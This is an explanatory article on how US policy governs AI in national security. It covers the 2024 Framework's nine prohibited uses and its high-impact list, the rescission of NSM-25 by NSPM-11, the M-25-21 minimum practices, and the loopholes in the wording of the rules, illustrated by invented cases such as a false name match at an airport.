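# Managing the risks of AI in national security: forbidden uses, bias, human oversight and accountability

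## What the rules are and which are in force

Governments manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in national security through rules, tests and institutions that control how their military, intelligence and border agencies use it. These agencies use AI to find targets, pick out suspects, write analysis and judge their own staff. The rules usually sort uses by danger, forbidding some, requiring safeguards for others and leaving the rest to ordinary management. The United States published a detailed set of rules in October 2024. President Donald Trump withdrew it in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave officials 90 days to write a new policy. As of early December 2026 that policy is not public, so working out what an American official must do today takes some effort.

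In an invented case, an engineer with permanent residence in the United States flies home from visiting family abroad. An AI system has scored every passenger by comparing names, travel histories and intelligence reports. It puts the engineer near the top of the list because a suspect's name, transliterated from another alphabet, matches the engineer's. A border officer with a long queue treats the score as a finding. The engineer spends the night in a holding room, may lose the right to live in the country, and cannot contest the evidence because it is classified. The mistake also harms the agency. Its officers have spent the night on the wrong person, the false match may spread to other agencies' databases, and if a judge asks why the officer acted, nobody may be able to explain what the score was based on.

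The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (the 2024 Framework), which accompanied a presidential memorandum of October 2024, would have given the agency duties at several points in this story. If a system significantly influenced whether the government labelled someone a terrorist or other threat, officials had to presume that it was high-impact, a category they could use only with extra safeguards. They had to test it in a realistic setting, look for large differences in accuracy between demographic groups where relevant, and train the officer in its limits. They could not let the AI make the final decision on entry. Whether the agency has any such duties today depends on the kind of computer system the AI runs on.

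### National security systems and the ordinary rules

American law separates *national security systems* from other government information systems. 44 U.S.C. 3552 defines them as systems whose function involves intelligence, cryptology for national security, command of military forces, or equipment that forms part of a weapon. The definition also includes systems on which military or intelligence missions directly depend, though that category excludes systems for routine business such as payroll, logistics and personnel management. Systems that hold classified information are covered too. *Trump Signs National Security Memo to Bolster Military, Intelligence System Cybersecurity* (Alger, 2026) describes national security systems as the country's most sensitive computers, which process classified material or support military and intelligence operations.

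The label applies to the system rather than the agency. Civilian departments own and operate such systems, as do the military and the spy agencies, according to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), an order on the systems' cybersecurity. The engineer's score could come from a classified intelligence database or an everyday border-control system, and different AI rules would apply to each. The distinction is not always clear even to insiders, and the same order gave officials 60 days to set up a working group to reconcile how civilian agencies identify and count the two kinds of system.

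Ordinary federal AI rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The government-wide rules it issued in March 2024, known as M-24-10, excluded national security systems. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a reply to public comments on the draft, gives mostly legal reasons. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which had commissioned the rules, required OMB to exclude these systems and called for a separate memorandum on them. The Advancing American AI Act, one of the statutes behind the rules, also gave OMB no authority over the intelligence community, the group of 18 American spy agencies. The exemption was a division of labour, and OMB did not suggest that AI in these systems was any safer. The ordinary rules would also be hard to apply to classified work, because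 they rely heavily on publishing information and agencies can publish little about such work.

Some commenters on the draft thought the definition was too broad and feared that an agency could cite a trivial security purpose to shield AI used in law enforcement or immigration. OMB answered that federal law limits the grounds for the designation and that agencies should not make it lightly. That is a fair reading of the statute, but the limit depends on agencies policing themselves, and a detained traveller has no practical way to check whether a system meets the definition.

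### From principles to the 2024 Framework

The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. AI was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In practice this meant that staff would exercise judgment and answer for outcomes, take deliberate steps against unintended bias, and understand and be able to audit their tools. They would also test each tool for a defined use, and keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaved. In July 2020 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence community, published six principles of its own. They committed the agencies to:

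- respect for the law and integrity
- transparency and accountability
- objectivity and equity
- human-centred development and use
- security and resilience
- grounding in science and technology

Most later rules elaborate on these ideas. The principles alone do not specify which uses to refuse, which tests to finish and by when, or who can grant an exception.

The 2024 documents were meant to fill that gap. On 24 October 2024 Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), usually called NSM-25, which Executive Order 14110 had called for. It had three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to build international rules. A classified annex covered more sensitive matters, including adversaries' use of AI. In NSM-25, Biden's White House also warned that without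 "responsible speed" the country risked losing ground to its competitors. NSPM-11 later repeated this warning more bluntly.

The detailed duties were in the 2024 Framework, which had four parts, or "pillars":

1. **Restrictions on use.** One list set out forbidden uses, a second set out uses that agencies had to presume were high-impact, and a third covered AI that affects federal employees, for instance in hiring or promotion.
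2. **Minimum practices.** These were the safeguards that an agency needed before and during a high-impact use. They ran from a written risk assessment and realistic testing to operator training, human oversight and continued monitoring.
3. **Cataloguing and monitoring.** Each agency had to list its high-impact uses every year for the president's national security adviser, appoint a Chief AI Officer and set up a board of senior officials to govern its AI.
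4. **Training and accountability.** Agencies had to train their staff, record who was responsible for assessing risk, and protect employees who reported misuse.

The 2024 Framework also covered uses of AI that M-24-10 had left out, so that every federal use was to fall under one or the other, apart from a few exclusions such as basic research. Agencies were not supposed to use a high-impact system if it failed its tests or if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks.

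The Framework's safeguards had weaknesses. Agencies had to obtain an independent evaluation only "to the extent practicable", and the evaluator could be the agency's own Chief AI Officer. The same officer could waive a minimum practice for up to a year at a time. No one could sue under the Framework, because it stated that it created no enforceable right against the government. NSPM-11 has the same disclaimer. Such rules bind officials through the chain of command, so their force depends on how much the people at the top want them followed.

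### A deadline under a new administration

The Framework's deadlines ran from the day it was issued. Agencies had 60 days, until 23 December 2024, to appoint their Chief AI Officers and boards. They had 180 days, until about 22 April 2025, to begin following the minimum practices, and 270 days to update their policies on data. Only the first deadline fell while Biden was in office. The deadline for the minimum practices fell three months into Trump's second term.

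By then much of the related policy had been revoked or replaced. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which started a review of the inherited policies. On 3 April OMB replaced M-24-10 with a new memorandum, M-25-21. In announcing the change, the White House (2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, who attributed the government's slow adoption of AI largely to "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes."

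NSM-25 and the 2024 Framework remained formally in force. However, the Framework's list of high-impact uses incorporated an appendix from M-24-10, and OMB rescinded M-24-10 nineteen days before the minimum practices were due. The Framework's general scope clause allowed for successor policies, but the line incorporating the appendix did not, so lawyers could have disagreed about which list applied.

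Outsiders cannot easily establish how far agencies had applied the minimum practices by April 2025, or at any time before June 2026. The yearly lists of high-impact uses went to the national security adviser, not to the public. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes AI in national security systems and everything within the intelligence community from the public inventories of federal AI. The Framework required departments to publish the number of waivers they had granted, but even a complete set of those totals would be little evidence of whether agencies had tested the remaining systems properly. The practices were formally binding for about thirteen months, and there is no good public evidence on whether they changed how agencies worked.

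### NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The memorandum does not define that phrase or mention the 2024 Framework by name, but the phrase clearly covers the Framework, because NSM-25 ordered it. It is less clear whether the phrase also covers guidance that departments wrote for themselves under NSM-25. Department heads must bring their policies into line with the new government-wide guidance once it appears. That could mean that their existing policies stand until then, or that those policies lapsed in June with NSM-25.

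NSPM-11 also has four pillars, though they do a different job from those of the Framework.

*Adoption* means getting the most advanced commercial models to national security staff "without delay" and removing unnecessary barriers. *Adaptation* means preferring commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and building AI in-house where security or the mission rules that out.

*Assurance*, the technical pillar, requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt has four properties that the White House defined. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions. A robust system keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended use. People can shape the internal behaviour of a steerable system towards a set of objectives, and they can monitor and correct a controllable one. The pillar also requires testing, as well as contract terms that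 stop a supplier from disabling or altering a system the military depends on.

*Accountability* bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. It makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance.

For the engineer at the airport, the practical difference is one of detail. The assurance pillar would support the argument that a system prone to confusing transliterated names is not reliable. It does not specify how often the agency must test for that fault, what error rate is too high, or what the officer should know before acting on a score. NSPM-11 leaves such matters to documents that other officials were to write:

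- By about 3 September 2026, 90 days after signature, a governance policy for AI in national security systems, with rules on implementation and reporting.
- By the same date, a classified annex.
- By about 3 October 2026, 120 days after signature, standard methods for testing and evaluating national security AI, along with a joint strategy on AI risk management and assurance.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that officials have issued the governance policy, the annex or the testing methods. They may still have met the deadlines, and agencies may already be working under new rules that outsiders have not seen. An annex of this kind is secret by design. The testing methods go first to two White House officials for review and are then published only "where appropriate". NSPM-11 does not require anyone to publish the governance policy, whereas NSM-25 directed that the Framework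 be made public as far as feasible.

The White House assigned the policy to the director of OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which it re-established a week later through NSPM-12. The committee has four members: the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), the Director of National Intelligence, OMB, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-making. The first three act through their chief information officers. The committee's stated objectives all concern cybersecurity. The White House named eight officials who may send advisers, including the attorney general but no privacy or civil liberties officer. Such a committee is clearly competent to keep intruders out of a database, but it is less clear how much it knows about a system that works as designed and still picks out the wrong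 person.

### M-25-21, the model for the new policy

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum known as M-25-21, is the best available guide to the missing policy, because NSPM-11 directs the drafters to "maximize consistency" with ordinary federal AI rules and gives that memorandum as the example.

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

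- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and similar programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

A use remains high-impact even if a person signs off on the decision, so the border officer's presence would not change how the agency classified the scoring system. OMB also listed purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer.

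A high-impact use brings seven minimum practices with it:

1. The agency tests the system before deployment, in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world. If the supplier will not share the code or data, the agency can query the system and study its answers.
2. It writes an impact assessment covering the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
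3. It monitors the system in use for faults and for changes in the surrounding conditions.
4. It trains and assesses the people who operate the system.
5. It provides human oversight suited to the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe.
6. It gives people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. It gives users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

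Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were meeting these requirements. OMB told them to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. Small pilot projects and systems with a waiver from the Chief AI Officer are exempt.

A policy that copied M-25-21 closely would be more protective than the 2024 Framework in some ways and less in others. The engineer might gain from it, because the sixth practice in M-25-21 extends to anyone affected by an AI-enabled decision. The Framework reserved its specific rights to notice and appeal for federal personnel, so a traveller could rely only on an agency's general complaints procedure. But M-25-21 has no list of forbidden uses. It also lacks the Framework's explicit instruction to look for significant differences in a model's performance between demographic groups, although its impact assessment does cover unlawful discrimination.

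The drafters have plenty of room to depart from the model, because they need to follow it only "to the extent appropriate". OMB also exempted the intelligence community from the model's high-impact rules altogether, even for AI outside national security systems. If the new policy kept that exemption, the seven practices would not apply to some of the agencies most likely to be flagging suspects.

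### What applies in December 2026

The table sets out the position for the three situations in which an agency might run the engineer's scoring system.

| Where the AI runs | Before 5 June 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A national security system, in any agency | The 2024 Framework: forbidden uses, minimum practices, yearly inventory | NSPM-11's general pillars and existing law; no detailed government-wide policy is public |
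| An ordinary system in a civilian agency or the Defense Department | M-25-21, including the seven minimum practices | The same |
| An ordinary system in the intelligence community | M-25-21, without the high-impact rules | The same |

Other rules continue to apply. A president cannot rescind the Constitution or the privacy statutes. The 2020 principles predate NSM-25 and do not depend on it, so the rescission does not obviously affect them. The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems is a separate policy, which NSPM-11 orders the department to update. Unlike the Framework, none of these rules specifies the steps an official must complete before switching on a high-impact system.

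Opinions of the change differ, partly because people are judging different things. The White House argues in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* that NSM-25 "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. The first charge has some basis, since the Framework directed Chief AI Officers to promote equity and inclusion in AI governance. The second is harder to reconcile with NSM-25, which directed agencies to encourage competition among suppliers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 puts nothing in place of the Framework's concrete steps. It also objects to the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional and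 privacy protections extend to noncitizens who count as US persons, including the engineer, who is a permanent resident.

Former officials reacted more calmly to NSPM-11. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published assessments by two of them in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memo treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements, and reads it as an attempt to build trust in technology that the government buys and cannot make for itself. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy, which is more striking because he helped write the Biden-era policies, as Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* points out. He doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out.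 Both he and Nguyen want Congress to get involved. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that the memo was not "a dramatic break". By contrast, Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls it a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

Horowitz and Shanahan seem to be right about the stated principles, since both presidents wanted fast adoption, tested systems and a human chain of command. EPIC is right about the operating detail, at least for now. All of these reactions date from the first days after Trump signed the memorandum, when the governance policy was not due for another three months. If that policy resembles M-25-21, EPIC's complaint about missing safeguards would be much weaker. If officials never issue it, or keep it secret, the case for continuity would rest on a few paragraphs of general language.

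## Deciding which uses are forbidden and which are high-risk

An official has to classify each use of an AI system before testing the system or training anyone to use it, because most of the later duties depend on the category. Under the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, the official first checked the use against nine prohibited purposes. If none applied, the official then asked whether the use was high-impact and whether it affected federal personnel. Other uses needed only ordinary management, although the White House encouraged agencies to follow the minimum practices for them too.

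The category also determined whether anyone could make an exception. A Chief AI Officer could waive a minimum practice for a high-impact system, but nobody could waive a prohibition, as Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* notes. An agency that found a prohibition unworkable had to get the Framework changed through a committee of deputies on the National Security Council.

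Officials had to decide separately whether each use of a product was forbidden or high-risk, because the same language model could translate a visitor's letter, summarise intercepted calls and score job applicants.

The details of the lists still matter after the rescission, because no public list has replaced them for national security systems and the intelligence agencies' own AI directive refers to them.

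### The nine prohibited uses

The Framework barred any use of AI that broke domestic or international legal obligations or posed "unacceptable levels of risk". It then named nine things that agencies could not use AI "with the intent or purpose" to do. The drafters did not attach a reason to each, but the value at stake is usually easy to infer:

1. **Profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of legal rights**, such as speech, association and assembly. This protects political freedom.
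2. **Unlawfully suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer.** This protects open debate and a fair legal process.
3. **Unlawfully disadvantage someone** because of ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion. This protects equal treatment.
4. **Detect, measure or infer a person's emotional state** from data about them, without a "lawful and justified reason". The Framework's example of a good reason is supporting the health of government staff who consent. This protects the privacy of a person's inner life.
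5. **Infer certain traits from biometric data alone.** Biometric data are measurements of the body, such as a face or a voice. The traits are religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity and political identity. This protects people from being classified by how they look or sound.
6. **Estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before an attack** without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. This protects civilians' lives.
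7. **Make the final decision on someone's immigration status, asylum claim or entry to the country.** This keeps a human official answerable for the outcome.
8. **Issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output** without a sufficient warning to the reader. This protects the reader's ability to judge how far to trust a report.
9. **Remove the human "in the loop"** from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This protects human control over the gravest decision a government can make.

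Several of these prohibitions are conditional. An agency could use AI to estimate casualties if it met the requirements for testing and oversight, and it could issue a report written entirely by AI if it warned the reader. Because these conditions were on the prohibited list, no Chief AI Officer could waive them.

Covington, a law firm, observed that OMB's 2024 memoranda on ordinary government systems had no categorical prohibitions. The rules for the most secret systems were stricter in this respect. Department heads also had to add their own prohibited or high-impact categories where their missions called for it. They had to publish those additions, although part of a list could be in a classified annex. An official who read only the White House's nine prohibitions could therefore miss a ban that applied.

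### The high-impact list and the category for federal staff

A use that passed the first check could still be high-impact. The Framework presumed that AI was high-impact if it "controls or significantly influences" the outcome of any of seven activities:

- identifying or tracking people in real time, based solely on biometrics, for military or law enforcement action
- classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist, insider threat or other national security threat, to inform decisions that could affect their safety, liberty, job, immigration status or constitutional rights
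- determining someone's immigration status, asylum claim or entry
- the activities listed in an appendix to OMB's M-24-10, when they take place in the United States, affect US persons or bear on immigration
- designing, testing or managing sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone could unintentionally turn into a weapon
- deploying malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, in a way that risks unintended behaviour, uncontrolled spread or physical damage to critical infrastructure
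- using AI as the sole means of producing and distributing finished intelligence analysis, meaning the evaluated reports that go to decision-makers

In expert reactions collected in October 2024 by Just Security, an online forum on security law, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center gave facial recognition and social media monitoring as examples of uses the OMB appendix added. The geographical limit matters a great deal for both. For instance, an agency triggered that presumption by monitoring Americans' posts, but not by monitoring those of foreigners abroad.

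Immigration decisions and AI-written intelligence appear on both the forbidden and high-impact lists. The Framework banned letting AI make immigration decisions alone and issuing intelligence reports without disclosing that AI wrote them. It treated milder versions of both uses as high-impact. For AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, it referred officials to the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09.

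The Framework had a separate category for AI uses that affected the government's own staff. It covered AI whose output was a "significant basis" for a decision with a legal, material or similarly serious effect on service members, federal civilian employees or people who had received a job offer. The Framework presumed that this included AI that significantly influenced hiring, pay, promotion, demotion, dismissal, performance ratings or medical diagnoses. These uses were subject to all the duties of a high-impact use, plus extra ones on consultation, notice and appeal. The wording left some doubt about whether the category covered applicants whom an AI rejected at an early stage, because the presumption covered hiring decisions in general but the definition mentioned only people who already had an offer.

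### Two tests with different reach

The seven activities were examples, and agencies also had to check every existing or planned use against a general definition. Under that definition, AI was high-impact if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, human rights, civil liberties, privacy, safety or a few similar interests. The threshold was lower for the listed activities, because AI can significantly influence an outcome without being a principal basis for it.

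Suppose an AI ranks 1,000 travellers by the likelihood that they have terrorist links. An analyst investigates the top 20 from scratch and recommends two for a watchlist. The analyst's own research is the principal basis for the recommendations, so on the general definition alone the agency could argue that the ranking tool is not high-impact. But the AI's ranking determined whom the analyst investigated, so it surely had a significant influence on who was classified as a threat. Because classifying people as threats is on the list, the tool is presumed high-impact.

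An activity that is not listed is treated differently. A naval staff might use an AI to forecast how a foreign government would react to a patrol. A bad forecast could start a crisis, so the risk is serious enough for the high-impact category, but the forecast must also be a principal basis for the staff's decision. If it is one of six inputs the staff weighs, it probably is not a principal basis, and the tool stays outside the category even if the forecast happened to decide the outcome. If the staff relies mainly on the forecast, the tool is high-impact. The Framework required only *a* principal basis, so a decision could have more than one.

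The Framework defined neither phrase and set no procedure for officials to rebut the presumption. Much therefore depended on the agencies, which each classified their own uses. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, suggested in Just Security that an interagency process should review high-impact operations, much as one reportedly does for targeted killings and offensive cyber operations. That would have made it harder for an agency to describe its own tool as a minor input. It would also have been slow, and probably unworkable for the many routine tools that meet one test or the other.

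The choice of test is open again because NSPM-11 ordered a new policy modeled on M-25-21, which also relies on the phrase "principal basis". If the drafters use that phrase without setting a lower threshold for listed activities, tools that narrow down a list for a human to examine would be the easiest to leave out of the high-risk category.

### Words that narrow the bans

Most of the nine prohibitions contain a word or phrase that narrows them. How much this matters depends on whether the high-impact list covers the uses they leave out.

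The phrase "with the intent or purpose" applies to all nine of the Framework's forbidden uses. A system that screens port workers for links to smugglers could, because of skewed data, flag members of one ethnic group far more often than others. If nobody intended that result, the Framework's ban on unlawful disadvantage does not apply, though anti-discrimination law might. The high-impact list covers the system if its flags label workers as security threats, and the agency must then check for such disparities. The list is less likely to cover an AI that directs patrols towards particular neighbourhoods in a foreign city, because that AI does not classify individuals.

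The word "solely" creates a wider gap. An agency that wants to track the organiser of a lawful protest can note that the organiser also travelled recently to a country of concern, so the tracking is no longer based solely on the exercise of rights. The tracking would count as high-impact if the agency monitored a US person's social media or labelled the organiser a threat.

The ban on inferring traits from biometrics has the same weakness, since an agency can learn a person's religion without biometric data. *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), testimony for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives the example of a tool that uses a mosque's social media posts and the presence of a person's phone near the mosque during services. Guariglia grants that such a tool would have strategic uses but objects that it can reveal sensitive facts about people whom nobody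 had probable cause to suspect. The high-impact list would probably apply if the worshippers were Americans. If they were foreigners abroad, it would apply only when the agency used the result to classify someone as a threat or as a principal basis for some other risky decision.

The high-impact list also uses the word "solely". Its presumption for real-time identification covers systems "based solely on biometrics", so a system that combines facial data with a phone signal falls outside both the ban and that presumption.

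The word "unlawfully" limits the bans on burdening speech and on disadvantaging people to conduct that the law already forbids. For instance, immigration law permits some distinctions by nationality, so an AI that gave extra scrutiny to visa applicants from one country might disadvantage them without breaking the law. The high-impact list covers this use because the AI would influence who may enter the country. The bans add mostly an internal check, by giving an agency's lawyers and managers a reason to stop a project that a court might never examine.

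The ban covers only a "final determination," so an AI can still recommend refusing entry and an officer can confirm the recommendation after a few seconds. In the invented airport case, the officer who took the engineer's score as a finding would not have breached the ban. The high-impact list works well here because it covers AI that significantly influences entry decisions, whether or not a person signs off on them. But no rule for sorting uses into categories can determine whether the officer properly reviews the recommendation.

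### Are the qualifiers justified?

There is a reasonable case for careful wording. Without "solely", an agency might be unable to track a terrorist recruiter, because recruiting involves speech and association. Without "unlawfully", a ban on burdening speech could cover ordinary secrecy rules, which restrict what officials may publish. The phrase about intent lets an official know in advance whether a project is allowed, whereas a ban on harmful effects might apply only after months of testing revealed one. Nobody could waive a prohibition, so an overbroad one that blocked something useful would have been hard to correct.

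Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued in Just Security that officials should keep reviewing both lists so that the lists did not unduly limit national security uses. Pugh's reasons were that the technology was changing quickly and that its benefits and drawbacks were hard to foresee.

Civil liberties lawyers replied that the qualifiers let agencies avoid the prohibitions too easily. Patel called most of the prohibitions "very narrowly scoped", and said that agencies can typically point to some factor besides speech when they target a person. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union made the same complaint about "solely", and said that the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI had long got around such limits by citing an additional purpose, "however vague or unfounded". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had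 worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, was encouraged that the Framework had prohibited uses at all, and that emotion detection was among them, but thought it was too early to tell whether the exceptions were "real edge cases" or very large loopholes.

The critics have the better argument about "solely". The recruiter example shows that an agency needs to be able to act on a mixture of speech and other evidence, but not that any other evidence, however thin, should be enough. Drafters could have met both concerns by requiring a written reason for the tracking that would be sufficient without the protected activity. The objection is weaker for "final determination" and "unlawfully", because the high-impact list covers most of the uses those words exempt from the ban. Both lists give the least protection to people outside the United States who are not US persons, since the presumption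 for monitoring and facial recognition mostly excludes them.

### Labelling reports that AI wrote

The ban on unlabelled AI reports also depends on the word "solely", and the CIA's plans show that this could soon matter. In April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He also described plans for AI "coworkers" that would help analysts draft key judgments, edit their prose and check drafts against professional standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written with no human involvement. If that is right, and the CIA circulated the report while the Framework was in force, the report needed a warning to the reader, which neither account mentions.

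The planned coworkers are harder to classify. Once an analyst has spent a few minutes rewriting a paragraph or adding a judgment, the report is arguably no longer based "solely" on AI output, so it could fall outside the Framework's list of forbidden uses even without a warning. It could also fall outside the list of uses presumed high-impact, because AI was not the "sole means" of producing it.

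ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive for the intelligence community, closes much of this gap. The Director of National Intelligence signed it three days before Biden left office. It requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive, for example through a watermark. That covers an AI draft that an analyst has edited. But the directive excuses agencies from giving notice when operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it, and the Framework's ban had no such exception. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data, AI Services Guidelines* describes an earlier ODNI standard on how officers should cite AI-generated reports and services in their analysis.

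Labeling AI-generated text is useful because readers tend to trust fluent prose. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Generative models can also produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, which analysts may spread when they share their work. A reader who knows that AI wrote a paragraph can at least ask for the underlying evidence.

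But labels may become less useful as AI spreads. Ellis expects AI coworkers in all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor. Almost every report might then carry the same notice, and readers would probably learn to ignore it. Readers would learn more from a label that identified which judgments an AI had drafted, though it would take more work to produce.

### What NSPM-11 forbids

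All of NSPM-11's prohibitions are in one sentence of its accountability pillar. They cover censorship, ideological bias and surveillance, though the White House prohibited only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance.

In some respects the sentence is broader than the 2024 list. It applies to developing AI as well as using it, and to every agency with a national security role, whether or not the AI runs on a national security system. Its ban on censorship is not limited to unlawful censorship, and its ban on ideological bias has no equivalent in the Framework.

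NSPM-11 is narrower than the Framework in other respects. The Framework's word "burden" might have covered surveillance that discourages speech without censoring anyone. NSPM-11's surveillance ban forbids only what the law or an agency's own chain of approval already forbids. If the mosque example were lawful and a supervisor had approved it, NSPM-11 would not forbid it. The assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz do not settle whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress has the authority to decide what "lawful" means.

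The table compares the nine older bans with NSPM-11 and with other public rules.

| Use banned in 2024 | Counterpart in NSPM-11 | Other law or policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking people solely for exercising their rights | Partial: the ban on unauthorized or unlawful surveillance | The Constitution and privacy statutes |
| Unlawfully burdening speech or the right to a lawyer | Yes for censorship, none for lawyers | The Constitution |
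| Unlawful disadvantage by race, religion, sex and similar traits | None | The Constitution, civil rights law and ICD 505 |
| Inferring emotions | None | No specific public rule |
| Inferring religion, race and similar traits from biometrics alone | None | No specific public rule |
| Casualty estimates without testing and trained oversight | None specific to these estimates | The law of war and military policy |
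| Final immigration decisions by AI | None | Immigration law, which assigns these decisions to officials |
| AI-only intelligence reports without a warning | None | ICD 505's labelling rule |
| Removing the human from nuclear decisions | None | Law and policy on nuclear command |

The bans on inferring emotions and on inferring traits from biometric data have been weakened the most. Existing privacy and discrimination law may cover some of these uses, but no public rule now specifically addresses them. Agencies can also easily buy commercial tools for both.

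ICD 505 may preserve some of the old list inside the intelligence community. It requires a common risk framework for the agencies that includes at least the use restrictions in NSM-25 and the 2024 Framework. Those restrictions apply even to free public AI tools, which the directive otherwise exempts. It is unclear whether such a requirement still applies once the document it refers to has been rescinded. The agencies might keep following the nine bans as their own policy, or their lawyers might conclude that the bans no longer apply. ODNI was already working on a new policy framework to speed up the adoption of AI and other technology, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026), so it may settle the question by replacing the old restrictions.

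### Three cases

The following invented cases apply the 2024 lists to tools of a kind that agencies could plausibly want.

An intelligence agency might use a language model to summarize thousands of intercepted foreign messages a day. If analysts use the summaries to decide what to read and write their reports from the originals, the use is neither prohibited nor presumed high-impact. If an analyst relies on a summary to nominate someone for a watchlist, the use is presumed high-impact because the AI has significantly influenced a threat classification. If the agency sends the summaries straight to policymakers as finished analysis, the use is also presumed high-impact, and it is prohibited unless each report carries a warning.

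The software is the same in all three situations, so an agency that categorized it only once, as a reading aid, could easily miss when busy analysts stopped opening the originals. Its managers would do better to record who may use the summaries and for what, and to categorize the tool again when that changes.

A department might use software that examines employees' logins, printing, travel and messages and scores each person's risk of being an insider threat. The high-impact list includes insider threats, so this use is presumed to be high-impact if the score helps decide whom security staff investigate and the result could affect someone's job. If the department also uses the score to dismiss people, the separate protections for federal personnel apply. These include notice when AI informed an adverse decision, and losing access to classified information can count as such a decision. Contractors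 do similar work in many agencies, but the definition of federal personnel does not mention them. A contractor would benefit from the testing and oversight required for high-impact uses but would have no specific right to notice.

The Framework would prohibit some versions of the tool. The department could not flag people solely for contacting a lawyer or attending a lawful protest. A feature that searched messages for anger or resentment would fall under the ban on inferring emotions, though the department might argue that catching spies qualifies for the exception for a "lawful and justified reason". The Framework's only example of such a reason involves health and consent, which suggests a narrower exception, but the text does not rule out the department's reading.

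**Face matching at a checkpoint abroad.** American soldiers scan the faces of people passing through a checkpoint and compare them with a list of wanted fighters. This use is not prohibited, provided that the system identifies individuals and does not guess their religion or ethnicity from their faces. It is presumed high-impact because it identifies people in real time, from biometrics alone, for military action.

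Now suppose the unit also matches each person's phone, which might well make the system more accurate. The system no longer relies "solely" on biometrics, so that presumption no longer applies, even though the soldiers are detaining the same people for the same reasons. The OMB appendix does not help a foreigner stopped abroad. An official could argue that matching a passer-by to the list amounts to classifying that person as a threat, or that the system meets the general definition because a match would be a principal basis for detaining someone. Either argument should return the system to the high-impact category, but an official has to make it, so adding the phone check would make the safeguards easier to avoid.

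## Buying AI: surveillance limits and the "any lawful use" dispute

An agency that buys a general-purpose AI model can use it for almost anything, including purposes neither side had in mind when they signed the contract. The law, the agency's own policy and the supplier's terms limit how it may use the model. These limits often overlap, but different people control them.

| Limit | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
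|---|---|---|
| The law | Congress, and judges when they interpret it | Courts, if someone affected finds out and can sue |
| Agency policy | The agency or the president | Supervisors and internal watchdogs |
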